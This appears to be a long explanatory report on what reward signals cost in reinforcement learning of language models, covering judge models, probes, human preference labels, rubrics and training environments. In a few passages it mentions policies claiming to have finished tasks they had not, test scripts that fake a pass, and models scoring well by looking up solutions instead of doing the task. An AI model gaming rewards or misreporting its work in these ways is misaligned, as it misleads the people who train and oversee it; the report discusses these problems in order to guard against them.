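The scores are percentages on the English part of HealthBench, where GPT-4o-mini gave the untrained policy 25.7. The single-judge bills for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek are approximate because they are shares of the RaRE bill. GPT-4o cost nearly 19 times as much as GPT-4o-mini but didn't produce a better policy. Since GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the main grader, Liu and colleagues also had a model from another company grade the same answers, and the gap between RaRE and GPT-4o was larger in its scores.

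Paying for a second judge helped only when the software took the judges' disagreements into account. Training on the plain average of scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 led to a result of 30.7, well below the 33.8 from training with DeepSeek alone. Ignoring the rollouts on which the two disagreed most, about 5% of the total, raised the result to 34.7. On science questions, the best setting for the RaRE pair ignored 24% of rollouts, all of which the developer had paid to generate and judge, and the improvement was not statistically significant over five training runs. The confidence intervals for the medical results only account for the choice of test questions, so repeating the training could change the scores by more than those intervals.

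Shorter answers save money because the policy writes less and the judge reads less. On a sample of 1,000 HealthBench questions, the policy that learned from GPT-4o-mini wrote 3,869 characters on average. With a penalty for length, it wrote 1,815 characters and scored slightly higher, at 31.4 instead of 29.6.

### Judges that search the web

Checking facts can cost far more than grading against a rubric, because the judge may need to search for each claim and read the results. If the judge runs q searches per rollout at a fee of s each, the searches add q·s to the price and their results increase t_in.

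In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to correct its own false statements. Its long answers contained about 64 checkable claims each, so at a hypothetical one cent per check, verifying every claim would cost about 64 cents per answer. Training rewarded the model only for its attempts to fix claims that a detector had flagged, but the team still estimated that scoring the first 300 steps using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about $344,064, or nearly $1,150 per step.

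Instead, the team used probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a text. Gemini graded a set of corrections and retractions with web search, and the team trained the probes to predict those grades. During reinforcement learning, the probes scored new attempts without searching the web. Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,818, roughly a ninetieth of the estimated cost of using Gemini.

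That comparison covers only the scoring of rollouts during training. The developer also has to pay for the labels that the probes learn from, much as with a reward model. A later fine-tuning experiment used all the examples for the two reward probes, and its settings imply a total of about 176,000. Labelling that many with a search-backed judge is expensive, but a developer can spread the cost over several runs.

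The trained policy, with its probes running alongside it, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the policy's own improvement, and most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the policy wrote, which made it more careful afterwards. Gemini both provided the training labels and graded the results, so any blind spots it has would affect both. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did not train a policy with Gemini's scores for comparison.

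The researchers tried a cheap language-model judge in an earlier version of the project, and the policy became more prone to false claims. They attribute this to the judge's inability to tell good corrections from bad ones. In a later test without training, Gemma did nearly 15 percentage points worse than the probes at choosing among 256 of its own attempted corrections. Gemma's internal activity apparently held useful information that didn't appear in its written ratings.

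### Judging a long computer session

An agent that uses a computer leaves a long record of screenshots, actions and reasoning. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 such records, some up to 100 steps long, and had people decide whether each task had succeeded. They then gave 27 judge models the last five screenshots and the text of every step from each record.

Judging the full set cost about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or 9.8 and 4.4 cents per verdict. At one verdict per rollout, judging 96,000 rollouts, the number in the HealthBench runs, would cost about $9,400 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $4,200 with GPT-5.5. Judges that cost less than $3 for the full set would cost less than $300 for the same number of rollouts.

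On the full set, Opus 4.8 was right 89.7% of the time, and a judge at one forty-second of the top price was only about 3 percentage points less accurate. On 284 hard cases, Opus scored 69.7% and the best judge under $3 scored 57.0%. Accuracy is misleading on the hard cases because 70% of them were failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would match Opus. The scores suggest that the best judge under $3 was Gemini 3 Flash, which recognised 86% of the hard successes but only 44% of the hard failures. Opus recognised about 70% of each. During training, a lenient judge would reward the policy for claiming to have finished a task that it hadn't, and paying more for a judge helps prevent this common mistake.

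Developers can cut some of the cost by sending the judge fewer screenshots. Sending three instead of five changed average accuracy by less than half a point, but leaving out the text of the agent's actions and reasoning lowered it by 7.2 points. More reasoning raised weak judges' accuracy by a few points and barely changed that of strong judges. A majority vote among the three best judges was about a point more accurate than the best judge alone, but cost several times as much. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, which limits how many errors a vote can correct.

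Sun and colleagues also trained two smaller judges, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, on verdicts from stronger judges. The two cost 30 to 60 times less per verdict than the frontier models. The larger one scored 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard cases, so it closed less than half of the gap between the best judge under $3 and Opus 4.8.

The training data came from a pool of 321,631 verdicts. At GPT-5.5's price of 4.4 cents each, the pool would have cost about $14,200, although the actual mix of judges may have been cheaper or more expensive. A developer who had to buy the pool would recover the money after about 333,000 verdicts from the new judge, or three and a half runs of 96,000 rollouts, not counting the cost of collecting the records and training the judge. Other developers can avoid most of these costs because the team released both models and the data.

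### Waiting for the judge

The API bill doesn't include the cost of GPUs that sit idle while the judge scores a batch. In the medical runs that Liu and colleagues timed, GPT-4o-mini scored a batch in about one second, and the two RaRE judges took about two seconds because the software called them one after the other. If all eight GPUs waited two seconds in each of 100 steps, the idle time would cost about 92 cents, compared with $4.46 for the judges. Calling both judges at the same time would shorten the wait.

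The wait can be much longer when an API limits the number of calls per minute. A HealthBench step with 960 rollouts needs about 4,100 calls with three criteria per call, or 11,100 with one. At a hypothetical limit of 1,000 calls per minute, the calls would take 4 or 11 minutes. Leaving eight GPUs idle for that long in each of 100 steps would cost about $110 or $300. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the idle GPUs would cost more than twice the $43 API bill.

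APIs can also change or stop working. Several went down during Plesner and colleagues' project, and some runs never finished because of unstable services or the cost of grading. DeepSeek V3.1 stopped returning the probabilities that RaRE needs, so Liu and colleagues had to switch models for later experiments. A developer who runs an open model on their own machines avoids these problems but has to pay for the machines.

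On one H100, Gemma 4 26B took about 0.51 seconds to judge each HealthBench rollout. At that rate, 96,000 rollouts take 13.6 GPU-hours and cost $27. The actual cost depends on how the judge fits into the training step. The estimates below assume that the rest of the run takes 24 hours on eight GPUs, which is true if the published figures are node-hours.

| Arrangement | Added GPU-hours | Added cost |
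|---|---|---|
| An extra GPU judges each batch after all its rollouts finish | 146 | $293 |
| An extra GPU judges each rollout as it finishes | 24 | $48 |
| The eight training GPUs stop and do the judging themselves | 14 | $27 |

In the first arrangement, the eight training GPUs wait about eight minutes per step for the extra GPU that runs the judge. The second arrangement avoids most of this wait because rollouts finish at different times, so the judge can start on the short answers while the policy is still writing the long ones. The judge needs only eight minutes of each 14-minute step, so one GPU can keep up unless too many rollouts finish at the end. The third arrangement appears to use the least GPU time, but the estimate leaves out the time to load the judge and then reload the policy. It also assumes that eight GPUs judge eight times as fast as one.

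Judging rollouts as they finish can't remove the delay entirely, because each group still has to wait for its last answer. The software can generate the next batch in the meantime if the developer accepts rollouts from a slightly older policy, as Zhou and colleagues did in their maths runs.

Overlapping judging with answer generation matters more when the judge is slow, such as the 72-billion-parameter model that Chen and colleagues tested. Reasoning also slows a judge down. In Plesner and colleagues' initial tests, Qwen3.5 397B took 28.5 seconds per task and Gemma 4 26B took 0.8 seconds. If the judge takes longer than the policy takes to generate its answers, it will delay training even with perfect overlap, unless the developer pays for more machines to run it.

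## What does a human preference label cost?

A person needs about a minute to choose between two short answers and several minutes if the answers are long, so wages make up much of the price of a preference label. A developer often pays for more than one person's time, because several people may label the same pair and some labels turn out to be unusable. The price of one usable label is

**h = k · (m/60) · w · (1 + v) / y**

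Here m is the minutes per comparison, w is the hourly pay, and k is the number of people who label each pair. The recruiting platform or vendor's fee, as a fraction of pay, is v, and y is the fraction of labelled pairs that the developer keeps.

### Minutes, wages and fees

In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items in each dataset. Each choice took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding pauses longer than 30 seconds. When they then explained their reasoning, each item took about six minutes in total.

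Long answers take longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. Marking passages in each answer as well added only 36 seconds, so most of the effort apparently went into reading. The researchers could use those marks to build extra training pairs, for a total of 10.4 pairs per item, or 44 seconds of work per pair. Only one pair per item was a person's direct comparison, and the rest were synthetic.

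For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers paid people £9 (about $12) an hour through Prolific, a recruitment platform, to label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech. Wages came to £234, and Prolific's fee added a third (£77.92). Including the fee, each comment cost 8.3 cents and took about 19 seconds of work.

Developers who pay per task can easily underestimate how long the task takes. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk earned $1.45 for 20 choices, which the researchers expected to take ten minutes. Workers took 26.1 minutes on average, so their hourly pay fell from the planned $8.70 to $3.33. Paying the planned rate for the actual time would have raised the price per choice from 7 cents to 19. The survey also included attention checks with an obvious right answer, which take up paid time without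 revealing a preference.

The table below puts these parts together. The expert's pay of $60 an hour and the discard rate of one fifth are assumptions.

| | Short answers, crowdworkers | Long answers, crowdworkers | Long answers, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per comparison | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Hourly pay | $12 | $12 | $60 |
| One person's pay | $0.20 | $1.40 | $7.00 |
| With a fee of one third | $0.27 | $1.87 | $9.33 |
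| People per pair | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Price per pair | $0.80 | $5.60 | $9.33 |
| Price per usable pair | $1.00 | $7.00 | $11.67 |

Actual prices for expert work are hard to find. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes basic examples as fairly cheap and scientific reports as extremely costly.

### A 67-cent label and a 6-cent label

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives a widely cited estimate of how much a developer saves by using a language model instead of people to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post.

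For the human side, they used the list price of Google Cloud's annotation service, which was $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words, or about $0.11 per unit. The post and both summaries averaged 304 words in total:

304 × $0.11 / 50 = $0.67

For the AI side, they used GPT-4's prices at the time, $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens. The model read 830 tokens and wrote 61. It then repeated the comparison with the summaries in the opposite order, because models tend to favour an answer for its position:

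2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

Lee and colleagues concluded that AI labelling was over ten times cheaper than human labelling. They note that the estimate leaves out annotator training, the difference in price between experts and crowdworkers, and setting up the AI labeller. It also covers only one annotator per pair. When they evaluated their finished policies, three people rated each item. With three annotators per pair, a label would cost about $2.

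The 6-cent figure for AI labels is incomplete too. In the team's method, the model writes its reasoning, then rereads the whole prompt along with that reasoning before giving a verdict. If the API charged for both readings, the price would be about 11 cents. The 6-cent figure is also based on the price of a different model from the Google PaLM 2 models that produced the labels in the experiments.

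AI labels have become much cheaper since then. At the Claude Opus 4.6 rates in the HealthBench tests, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the original pair of calls would cost 1.1 cents. With Gemma 4 26B, they would cost about 0.015 cents. If a human label still costs 67 cents, that is 59 times the cost of one from Opus and more than 4,000 times the cost of one from Gemma.

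In these experiments, the cheaper AI labels worked about as well as human labels. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. In direct comparisons, the two policies tied. On conversations designed to test safety, raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human labels. On summaries, however, the reward model trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels.

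Lambert describes human labels as noisy but with little bias, and AI labels as biased but with little noise. Paying three people to label the same comparison and combining their choices therefore removes some of the noise, but asking the same model again may only repeat its bias. When Lee and colleagues sampled 16 lines of reasoning for each comparison, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, despite the many extra tokens generated.

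### Three annotators compared with GPT-3.5

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report a second pair of prices in *HRLAIF*, from the Chinese company Tencent. They collected nine answers to each prompt, which makes 36 possible pairs. Having three annotators label a pair cost ¥6.3, or about 90 cents at seven yuan to the dollar. Labelling all the answers to a prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo cost ¥0.32, less than 5 cents.

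The team's price per prompt for human labels doesn't match its price per pair. Labelling 36 pairs at ¥6.3 each costs ¥226.8, but the team gives about ¥150, enough for only 24 pairs. A bulk discount or skipping pairs whose order follows from other comparisons could explain the gap, but the team mentions neither. At these two prices per prompt, human labels for the project's 18,500 prompts would have cost between ¥2.8 million and ¥4.2 million, compared with about ¥5,900 for the AI labels.

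That makes human labelling 470 to 710 times as expensive as model labelling, while Lee and colleagues found a factor of about 12. Much of the difference arises because this estimate uses three annotators per pair and a much cheaper model.

The model's labels were also often wrong. Human evaluators checked 500 pairs in each main category and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo had chosen correctly on 78% of open questions, 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions. After training on these labels, the policy won more side-by-side comparisons, but the share of its answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points.

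Li and colleagues then used reference answers to separate correct responses from wrong ones before asking the model to compare the correct ones. Labelling accuracy rose to 80% on maths and 82% on multiple-choice questions, while the price rose only to ¥0.35 per prompt. Satisfaction ended 2.08 points above its starting level, although this version of the training also included 1,000 extra safety prompts. The test set had 240 prompts, so the earlier fall and this rise amount to only 11 and 5 answers. Writing the reference answers also adds to the preparation cost.

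### What vendors charge

As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one piece of human preference data at around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He puts AI feedback from a frontier model at less than one cent.

Meta's purchase of preference labels for its Llama 2 models is the largest with a public cost estimate. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* puts the total at $6 million to $10 million for more than a million comparisons, or roughly $6 to $10 each. Lambert and others reached that estimate on a podcast by extrapolating from the price per comparison in public contracts, so Meta may have paid a different amount.

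Smaller teams buy labels in a similar way. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert says a typical contract costs about $500,000 and delivers the data in several batches. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, he adds that delivery might take six weeks, and treats $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract. He doesn't say how many labels that buys, but it would be 500,000 at $1 each or 50,000 at $10 each.

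The developer probably won't use all the labels it buys. The first weekly batches help the developer and the vendor refine the instructions, and the developer often has to throw out much of them. If two of six equal batches are unusable, each usable label effectively costs 50% more. The developer hopes to see the data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week.

Interconnects describes a six-week purchase of preference labels by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, where Lambert worked at the time. The team wasn't ready to turn the labels into better results, but the contract continued, so it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. Vendors schedule their workers weeks or months ahead, so customers can't easily pause. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never contributes to a final model.

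### Why published prices differ so widely

Two more estimates fall between the crowdwork prices and the contract prices. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators labelled pairs at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples collected.

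| Source | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* | $0.07 | One choice, worker's pay only |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.08 | One label on a short comment, with the platform's fee |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10–$0.70 | One pair, trained annotators |
| Lee and colleagues | $0.67 | One pair of summaries, one annotator, list price |
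| Li and colleagues | about $0.90 | One pair, three annotators |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | $1.30–$1.55 | One sample, labour only |
| Lambert | $1 or more | One piece of preference data |
| Interconnects | $6–$10 | One comparison for Llama 2, estimated from contracts |

Reading time and repeated labelling explain much of the range in label prices. A long comparison can take seven times as long as a short one, and using three annotators triples the cost, so one label can cost 21 times as much as another even if all annotators earn the same wage. Expert pay widens the gap further, while a platform fee of one third matters much less.

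The prices also cover different things. Some include only what a worker earned for choosing an answer, while a contract price may also include the vendor's recruiting, management and checking. A price per prompt can cover several comparisons. In the Tencent project, labelling a whole prompt cost at least 24 times as much as labelling one pair, so Lambert's figure of over $10 per prompt doesn't necessarily mean $10 per label.

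Prices for AI labels also differ in what they cover. In *Human or Synthetic?*, a synthetic pair cost 1.0 cents for helpfulness data and 1.9 cents for summaries. These prices cover both generating the conversations and labelling them.

### One set of labels, many scored rollouts

If people scored all 96,000 rollouts of the HealthBench run at $1 each, the labels would cost $96,000. The annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, scoring the 960 rollouts in each step would take 2 to 3.5 days, and 100 steps would take 32 to 48 weeks. Keeping eight GPUs reserved the whole time at $2 an hour each would add $86,000 to $129,000.

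The developer could instead buy 20,000 labels and train a reward model on them. The estimate below assumes that each answer and its prompt total 2,000 tokens, and that the reward model costs the same to train and run as Qwen3-8B does at Thinking Machines.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 20,000 labels at $1 | $20,000 |
| Training the reward model, two passes through the data | $70 |
| Scoring 96,000 rollouts | $37 |

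The total is about $20,100, or 21 cents per rollout. At the same speed, labelling would take people seven to ten weeks, but they would finish before the run began, so no GPUs would sit idle. Using the reward model for ten runs of the same size would cut the cost to 2.1 cents per rollout.

The savings last only as long as the reward model gives reliable scores. It usually learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, and Lee and colleagues explain that the policy's answers become less like those examples during training. The developer then has to sample new answers, pay people to compare them, and train the reward model again. If one run needed two sets of 20,000 labels, the cost would double to about 42 cents per rollout. With five sets, the labels would cost $100,000, more than labelling every rollout directly.

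Meta collected the preference labels for Llama 2 in 14 stages, with an average of about 71,000 comparisons per stage. At $6 to $10 per comparison, each stage would cost between $430,000 and $710,000, about the size of the contracts that Lambert describes.

Old labels are also hard to reuse for a different model. The developer can give the same prompts to the new model, but nobody has compared its answers. Interconnects points out that this would be a problem for any company that bought a large set of labels and tried to use it for many customers.

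When the labels come from a model, the developer can avoid the problem by having the model score the rollouts directly. Lee and colleagues tried this with the smallest PaLM 2 model. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from a model of the same size. Adjusted for length, the figure was 56%.

### Sending only the hardest pairs to people

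A developer can also buy fewer human labels and let a model handle the easy pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, a different team from the one behind *TinyV*, tested this on two public datasets. One has 161,000 pairs of answers from conversations with an AI assistant, and the other has 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the pairs.
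2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and uses it to score both answers in each pair. It then ranks the pairs by how far the score of GPT-4o's preferred answer exceeds the score of the other one.
3. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right. If the gap is strongly negative, the software reverses the label automatically. People label the next pairs up from the bottom of the ranking, where GPT-4o's mistakes are common.
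4. The next reward model learns from the human labels, each repeated four times, and from the AI labels that seem most reliable. The software leaves out many of the uncertain pairs at first and includes more of them later.
5. The cycle repeats, with people labelling another 4% of the pairs each time.

To save labels, the team ran this process on a random quarter of each dataset, then had the final reward model label the rest. Humans labeled 4% of that quarter in each of six rounds, which comes to 6% of the whole dataset. For the conversations, that is about 9,700 human labels, which at $1 each would cost $9,700 instead of $161,000. AI labels at one cent each would add at most $1,600.

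On the conversations, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7% accurate, and the reward model reached 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the pairs. On the summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%. Each human label on a carefully chosen pair improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as one on a randomly chosen pair for the conversations, and 5.3 times as much for the summaries.

The team then used Direct Preference Optimization to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting model.

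| Labels used for training | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human labels on every pair, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The corrections in the last row make the experiment less realistic. The team took the human labels from existing datasets and had no new pairs labelled. To look for mistakes, it trained a reward model on all of these labels. It then reversed every label that did not match the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. The corrected labels served as the human answers in the experiments and as the standard for measuring accuracy.

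The 6% of labels that RLTHF used contained information from the other 94%. A developer starting without any human labels couldn't make the same corrections and might get worse results. The corrected labels are also easier for a reward model to learn, because another reward model had removed labels that didn't fit its predictions.

Hard pairs may cost more than average to label. If a hard pair takes a person seven minutes and an ordinary pair takes one, labelling only a hard 6% of the data costs 42% as much as labelling all of it at the ordinary price. The saving would be 58%, compared with a 94% reduction in the number of labels.

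Each round of labelling also adds a delay, since the team has to train a new reward model and then wait for people to label the next pairs. Splitting the labels across several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points over buying them all at once, but very small batches gave no significant further benefit. Xu and colleagues recommend about two batches.

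## What does it cost to prepare a task so that it can be scored?

A doctor who spends seven minutes grading each of 320 answers to a medical question needs about 37 hours. If the doctor instead spends 18 minutes writing a rubric, a judge model can use it to grade all 320 answers and any that later runs produce. For a program check, someone likewise writes a reference answer or a set of tests once, and code then scores every answer. With both methods, the amount of human work depends on the number of tasks, not the number of answers the policy generates.

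Developers can take tasks from textbooks, contests and public code, pay people to make new ones, or generate them with software. Existing tasks look free because a teacher, contest organiser or programmer already did the work for another purpose. A task made to order can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Problems with reference answers

A contest problem usually comes with an official solution, but the developer still has to find out whether it suits training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper about a reasoning model from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes how the team reduced hundreds of thousands of maths problems to nearly 50,000:

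1. The team removed incomplete and duplicate problems, and any that overlapped with common benchmarks.
2. It dropped proofs, problems with several parts, and true-or-false questions, which a policy can guess. It rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones.
3. A model extracted the final answer from each reference solution. The team kept a problem only if its rule-based checker could read that answer.
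4. A strong reasoning model tried each remaining problem ten times, and the team kept those with a pass rate above zero and below 90%.

The last step costs money even if the problems are free. If 200,000 problems reached it, ten attempts per problem at three cents each would cost $60,000. If 50,000 of those problems were kept, that would be $1.20 for each one.

Software can also create problems together with their answers. The same team generated about 53,000 logic puzzles of 41 types, including ciphers and Sudoku. Each type needed code to generate puzzles at a chosen difficulty and code to check the solutions. If each type took an engineer 40 hours at $100 an hour, the work would cost $164,000, or about $3 per puzzle. Generating twice as many puzzles would roughly halve the cost per puzzle, but the policy would still train on only 41 types.

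### Repositories with working tests

Public code repositories contain many bug reports with a programmer's fix attached. To turn one into a task, the developer needs a container image for the repository, a script that runs the relevant tests, and evidence that the tests pass with a working fix and fail with a broken one.

*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated task preparation with agents running on DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model. One agent read the repository's setup instructions, another wrote the recipe for the container image, and a third wrote the test script. Software then ran the tests twice and accepted the task only if they failed on the original code and passed after the programmer's fix. Another agent read the results, sent corrections to the others, and looked for scripts that faked a pass.

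The agents worked through about 572,000 proposed code changes and produced 45,320 working tasks, a yield of 8%. Construction cost $891,000, or $19.66 per task. The team used 64 machines with 32 cores each for about two weeks. At $0.04 per core-hour, that computing would cost $27,500, so most of the money probably went on calls to the model.

Many tasks that passed the automatic test were still poor. In one, the fix described in the bug report was to check a full identifier, but the tests accepted a check of its first seven characters. In another, the bug report included the file name and the text to change, which left almost nothing to solve. The team spent another $576,000 having a model attempt each task four times and kept the tasks it solved once or twice, which left about 9,000 environments. The full $1.47 million comes to $163 per remaining environment, eight times the construction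 price.

Part of that $163 paid for fine-tuning data, because the team kept about 13,000 successful solutions and used them to fine-tune models. The selection also depends on the model that attempted the tasks. A developer with a much stronger model might find many of the 9,000 tasks too easy and some of the rejected ones the right difficulty.

Low yields are normal for this kind of work. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that an earlier project, SWE-rebench, kept 21,336 tasks from 450,000 proposed changes. Automatic builds also fail. The system in *EnvAgent* (2026) produced a working container for 67% to 91% of the 54 repositories tested, depending on the model it used. If a third of builds fail and each failure costs as much as a success, a working environment costs 50% more than a single build.

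Developers can lower the cost of each task by creating many tasks from one working repository. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-smith, a method in which software inserts new bugs, for example by removing a loop or asking a model to introduce a subtle error. The software keeps a bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. The developer installs the repository once and can then produce tasks throughout its code.

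### Rubrics

Experts usually write rubrics in several stages. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, an expert supplied a reference answer and a language model drafted criteria from it. An expert then wrote the detailed criteria, and a second expert in the same field reviewed them and sent back any that were inadequate. Senior experts also checked about 30% of the tasks.

Three projects published enough to give a price per rubric.

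| Rubric | Who wrote it | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | Clinicians, 17.7 minutes each | $29.50 |
| Clinical notes | o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | $0.02 |
| Legal questions, with a reference answer | Three experts in turn | about $177 |
| Coding tasks | An agent that explores the repository | about $0.25 |

The clinical figures come from *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which values the clinicians' time at $100 an hour. In *LexRubric* (2026), each legal expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per question. Three experts worked on every question, so 872 questions cost about $154,000. The coding price comes from *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026). That price depends on prompt caching, and without caching the median would be $1.16.

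If people still have to correct a model's drafts, the drafts save less money than the gap between $29.50 and two cents suggests. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of presentation tasks, two language models drafted the rubrics, including the code that scores each item. Six people then spent about 150 hours together revising them, which would cost $15,000 at $100 an hour.

On the clinical notes, replacing the experts' rubrics with ones written by o3 didn't reduce agreement about how to rank the systems being tested, at least in the later experiments. That is encouraging, but ranking a few systems over hundreds of cases is easier than scoring one answer correctly. Averaging over many cases can cancel out errors in individual rubrics, but training rewards a policy for exploiting each error. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that people still wrote most of the rubrics that AI companies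 bought.

A human-written rubric can easily cost more than the judge that uses it. If a $29.50 rubric is used to score eight rollouts, preparation costs $3.69 per rollout, while Claude Opus 4.6 costs 13.3 cents to mark a HealthBench answer one criterion at a time. The rubric would have to be used for about 220 rollouts before its cost per rollout fell to that of the Opus verdict, and for more than 65,000 to match Gemma 4 26B, which costs 0.045 cents per answer. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics.

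### Tasks made to order

Barber and Denain give the best public account of what AI companies pay, in an early 2026 article for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people at companies that sell training environments or train models. Several agreed on a rough price of $200 to $2,000 per task. One founder had heard of $20,000, but rarely, a price Barber and Denain link to especially complex software tasks.

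An agent learning to use websites or office software also needs working copies to practise on, which vendors build. Kourabi and Patel put a simple website copy at about $20,000, and one of Epoch's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, the workplace chat service. The blogger andersonbcdefg writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that leading companies regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of business software such as Salesforce.

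Each of these copies can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 website used for 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each, and a $300,000 product copy adds $1,500. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 200 of them would cost $4 million. Coding environments more often contain a single task, because setting up a repository is comparatively cheap.

The price also depends on whether the vendor can sell the same task to other customers. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. At that ratio, a task that costs $500 in a non-exclusive sale would cost $2,000 to $2,500 in an exclusive one. Scale AI's *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data* advertises non-exclusive, ready-made tasks and environments that customers license and receive within weeks.

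Part of the money pays for quality control. Interviewees worried most about models that get a high score without doing the task, for instance by searching for the solution or looking up later versions of the code. One founder said it takes many rounds of revision to prevent this. Vendors also have to show that a task is difficult but possible. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 50 cents each, 64 attempts add $32 to the cost of preparing the task. A second expert may also have to solve it without seeing the answer.

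### Pricing every sample at $100

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that data now costs more than the computing that uses it. They estimate that the roughly 140,000 training samples behind MiniMax-M1 would have cost $14 million at $100 each, 28 times the roughly $500,000 spent on computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they value about 600 samples at $60,000, compared with $360 of computing.

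The $100 is the assumed cost of having a person label one sample, and neither team is known to have paid it. Zhu and Kang point out that even if their estimates were ten times too high, data would still cost about three times as much as computing for MiniMax-M1 and 17 times as much for SkyRL-SQL.

For MiniMax-M1, the estimate could be off by more than that. The company reports a GPU rental bill of $534,700, or $3.82 for each of its 140,000 samples. Data cost more than GPU rental only if the average sample cost more than $3.82, and most samples came from public sources or software. The estimate below uses the illustrative prices above, assumes $1 for each programming problem, and takes "several thousand" repository tasks to mean 5,000.

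| Tasks | Number | Assumed cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems from contests and public sources | 50,000 | $1.20 | $60,000 |
| Logic puzzles generated by software | 53,000 | about $3 | $164,000 |
| Public programming problems, some with model-written tests | 30,000 | $1 | $30,000 |
| Repository tasks from GitHub | 5,000 | $20 | $100,000 |
| All | 138,000 | about $2.60 | $354,000 |

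On these assumptions, preparation cost two thirds as much as the GPUs. The table leaves out 25,000 general tasks, such as creative writing, for which models wrote many of the reference answers. MiniMax also had people label a set of examples to test its reward model, at an unknown cost. The true total could well exceed the GPU bill, but $14 million is closer to the cost of replacing all the inherited material than to what MiniMax probably spent.

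The SkyRL-SQL comparison depends less on the price per sample because the computing was so cheap. Liu, Hegde and colleagues trained on 653 samples (*SkyRL-SQL*, 2025), so data costs more than computing at any price above 55 cents per sample. But the developers may have paid almost nothing for the data. *SkyRL-SQL* compares its 653 samples with the 2.5 million used for an earlier model, and *OmniSQL* (2025) describes how those examples were synthesised without extensive human work. If the 653 samples came from a similar process, nobody actually spent the $60,000.

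Zhu and Kang also estimate that the major data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of computing for leading models released that year. The revenue includes everything customers bought, but the computing cost includes only final training runs. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the final runs, and including that compute would make computing cost more than the labelling companies' revenue. The revenue figures are also uncertain, since Zhu and Kang cite about $870 million for Scale AI in 2024, while Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion.

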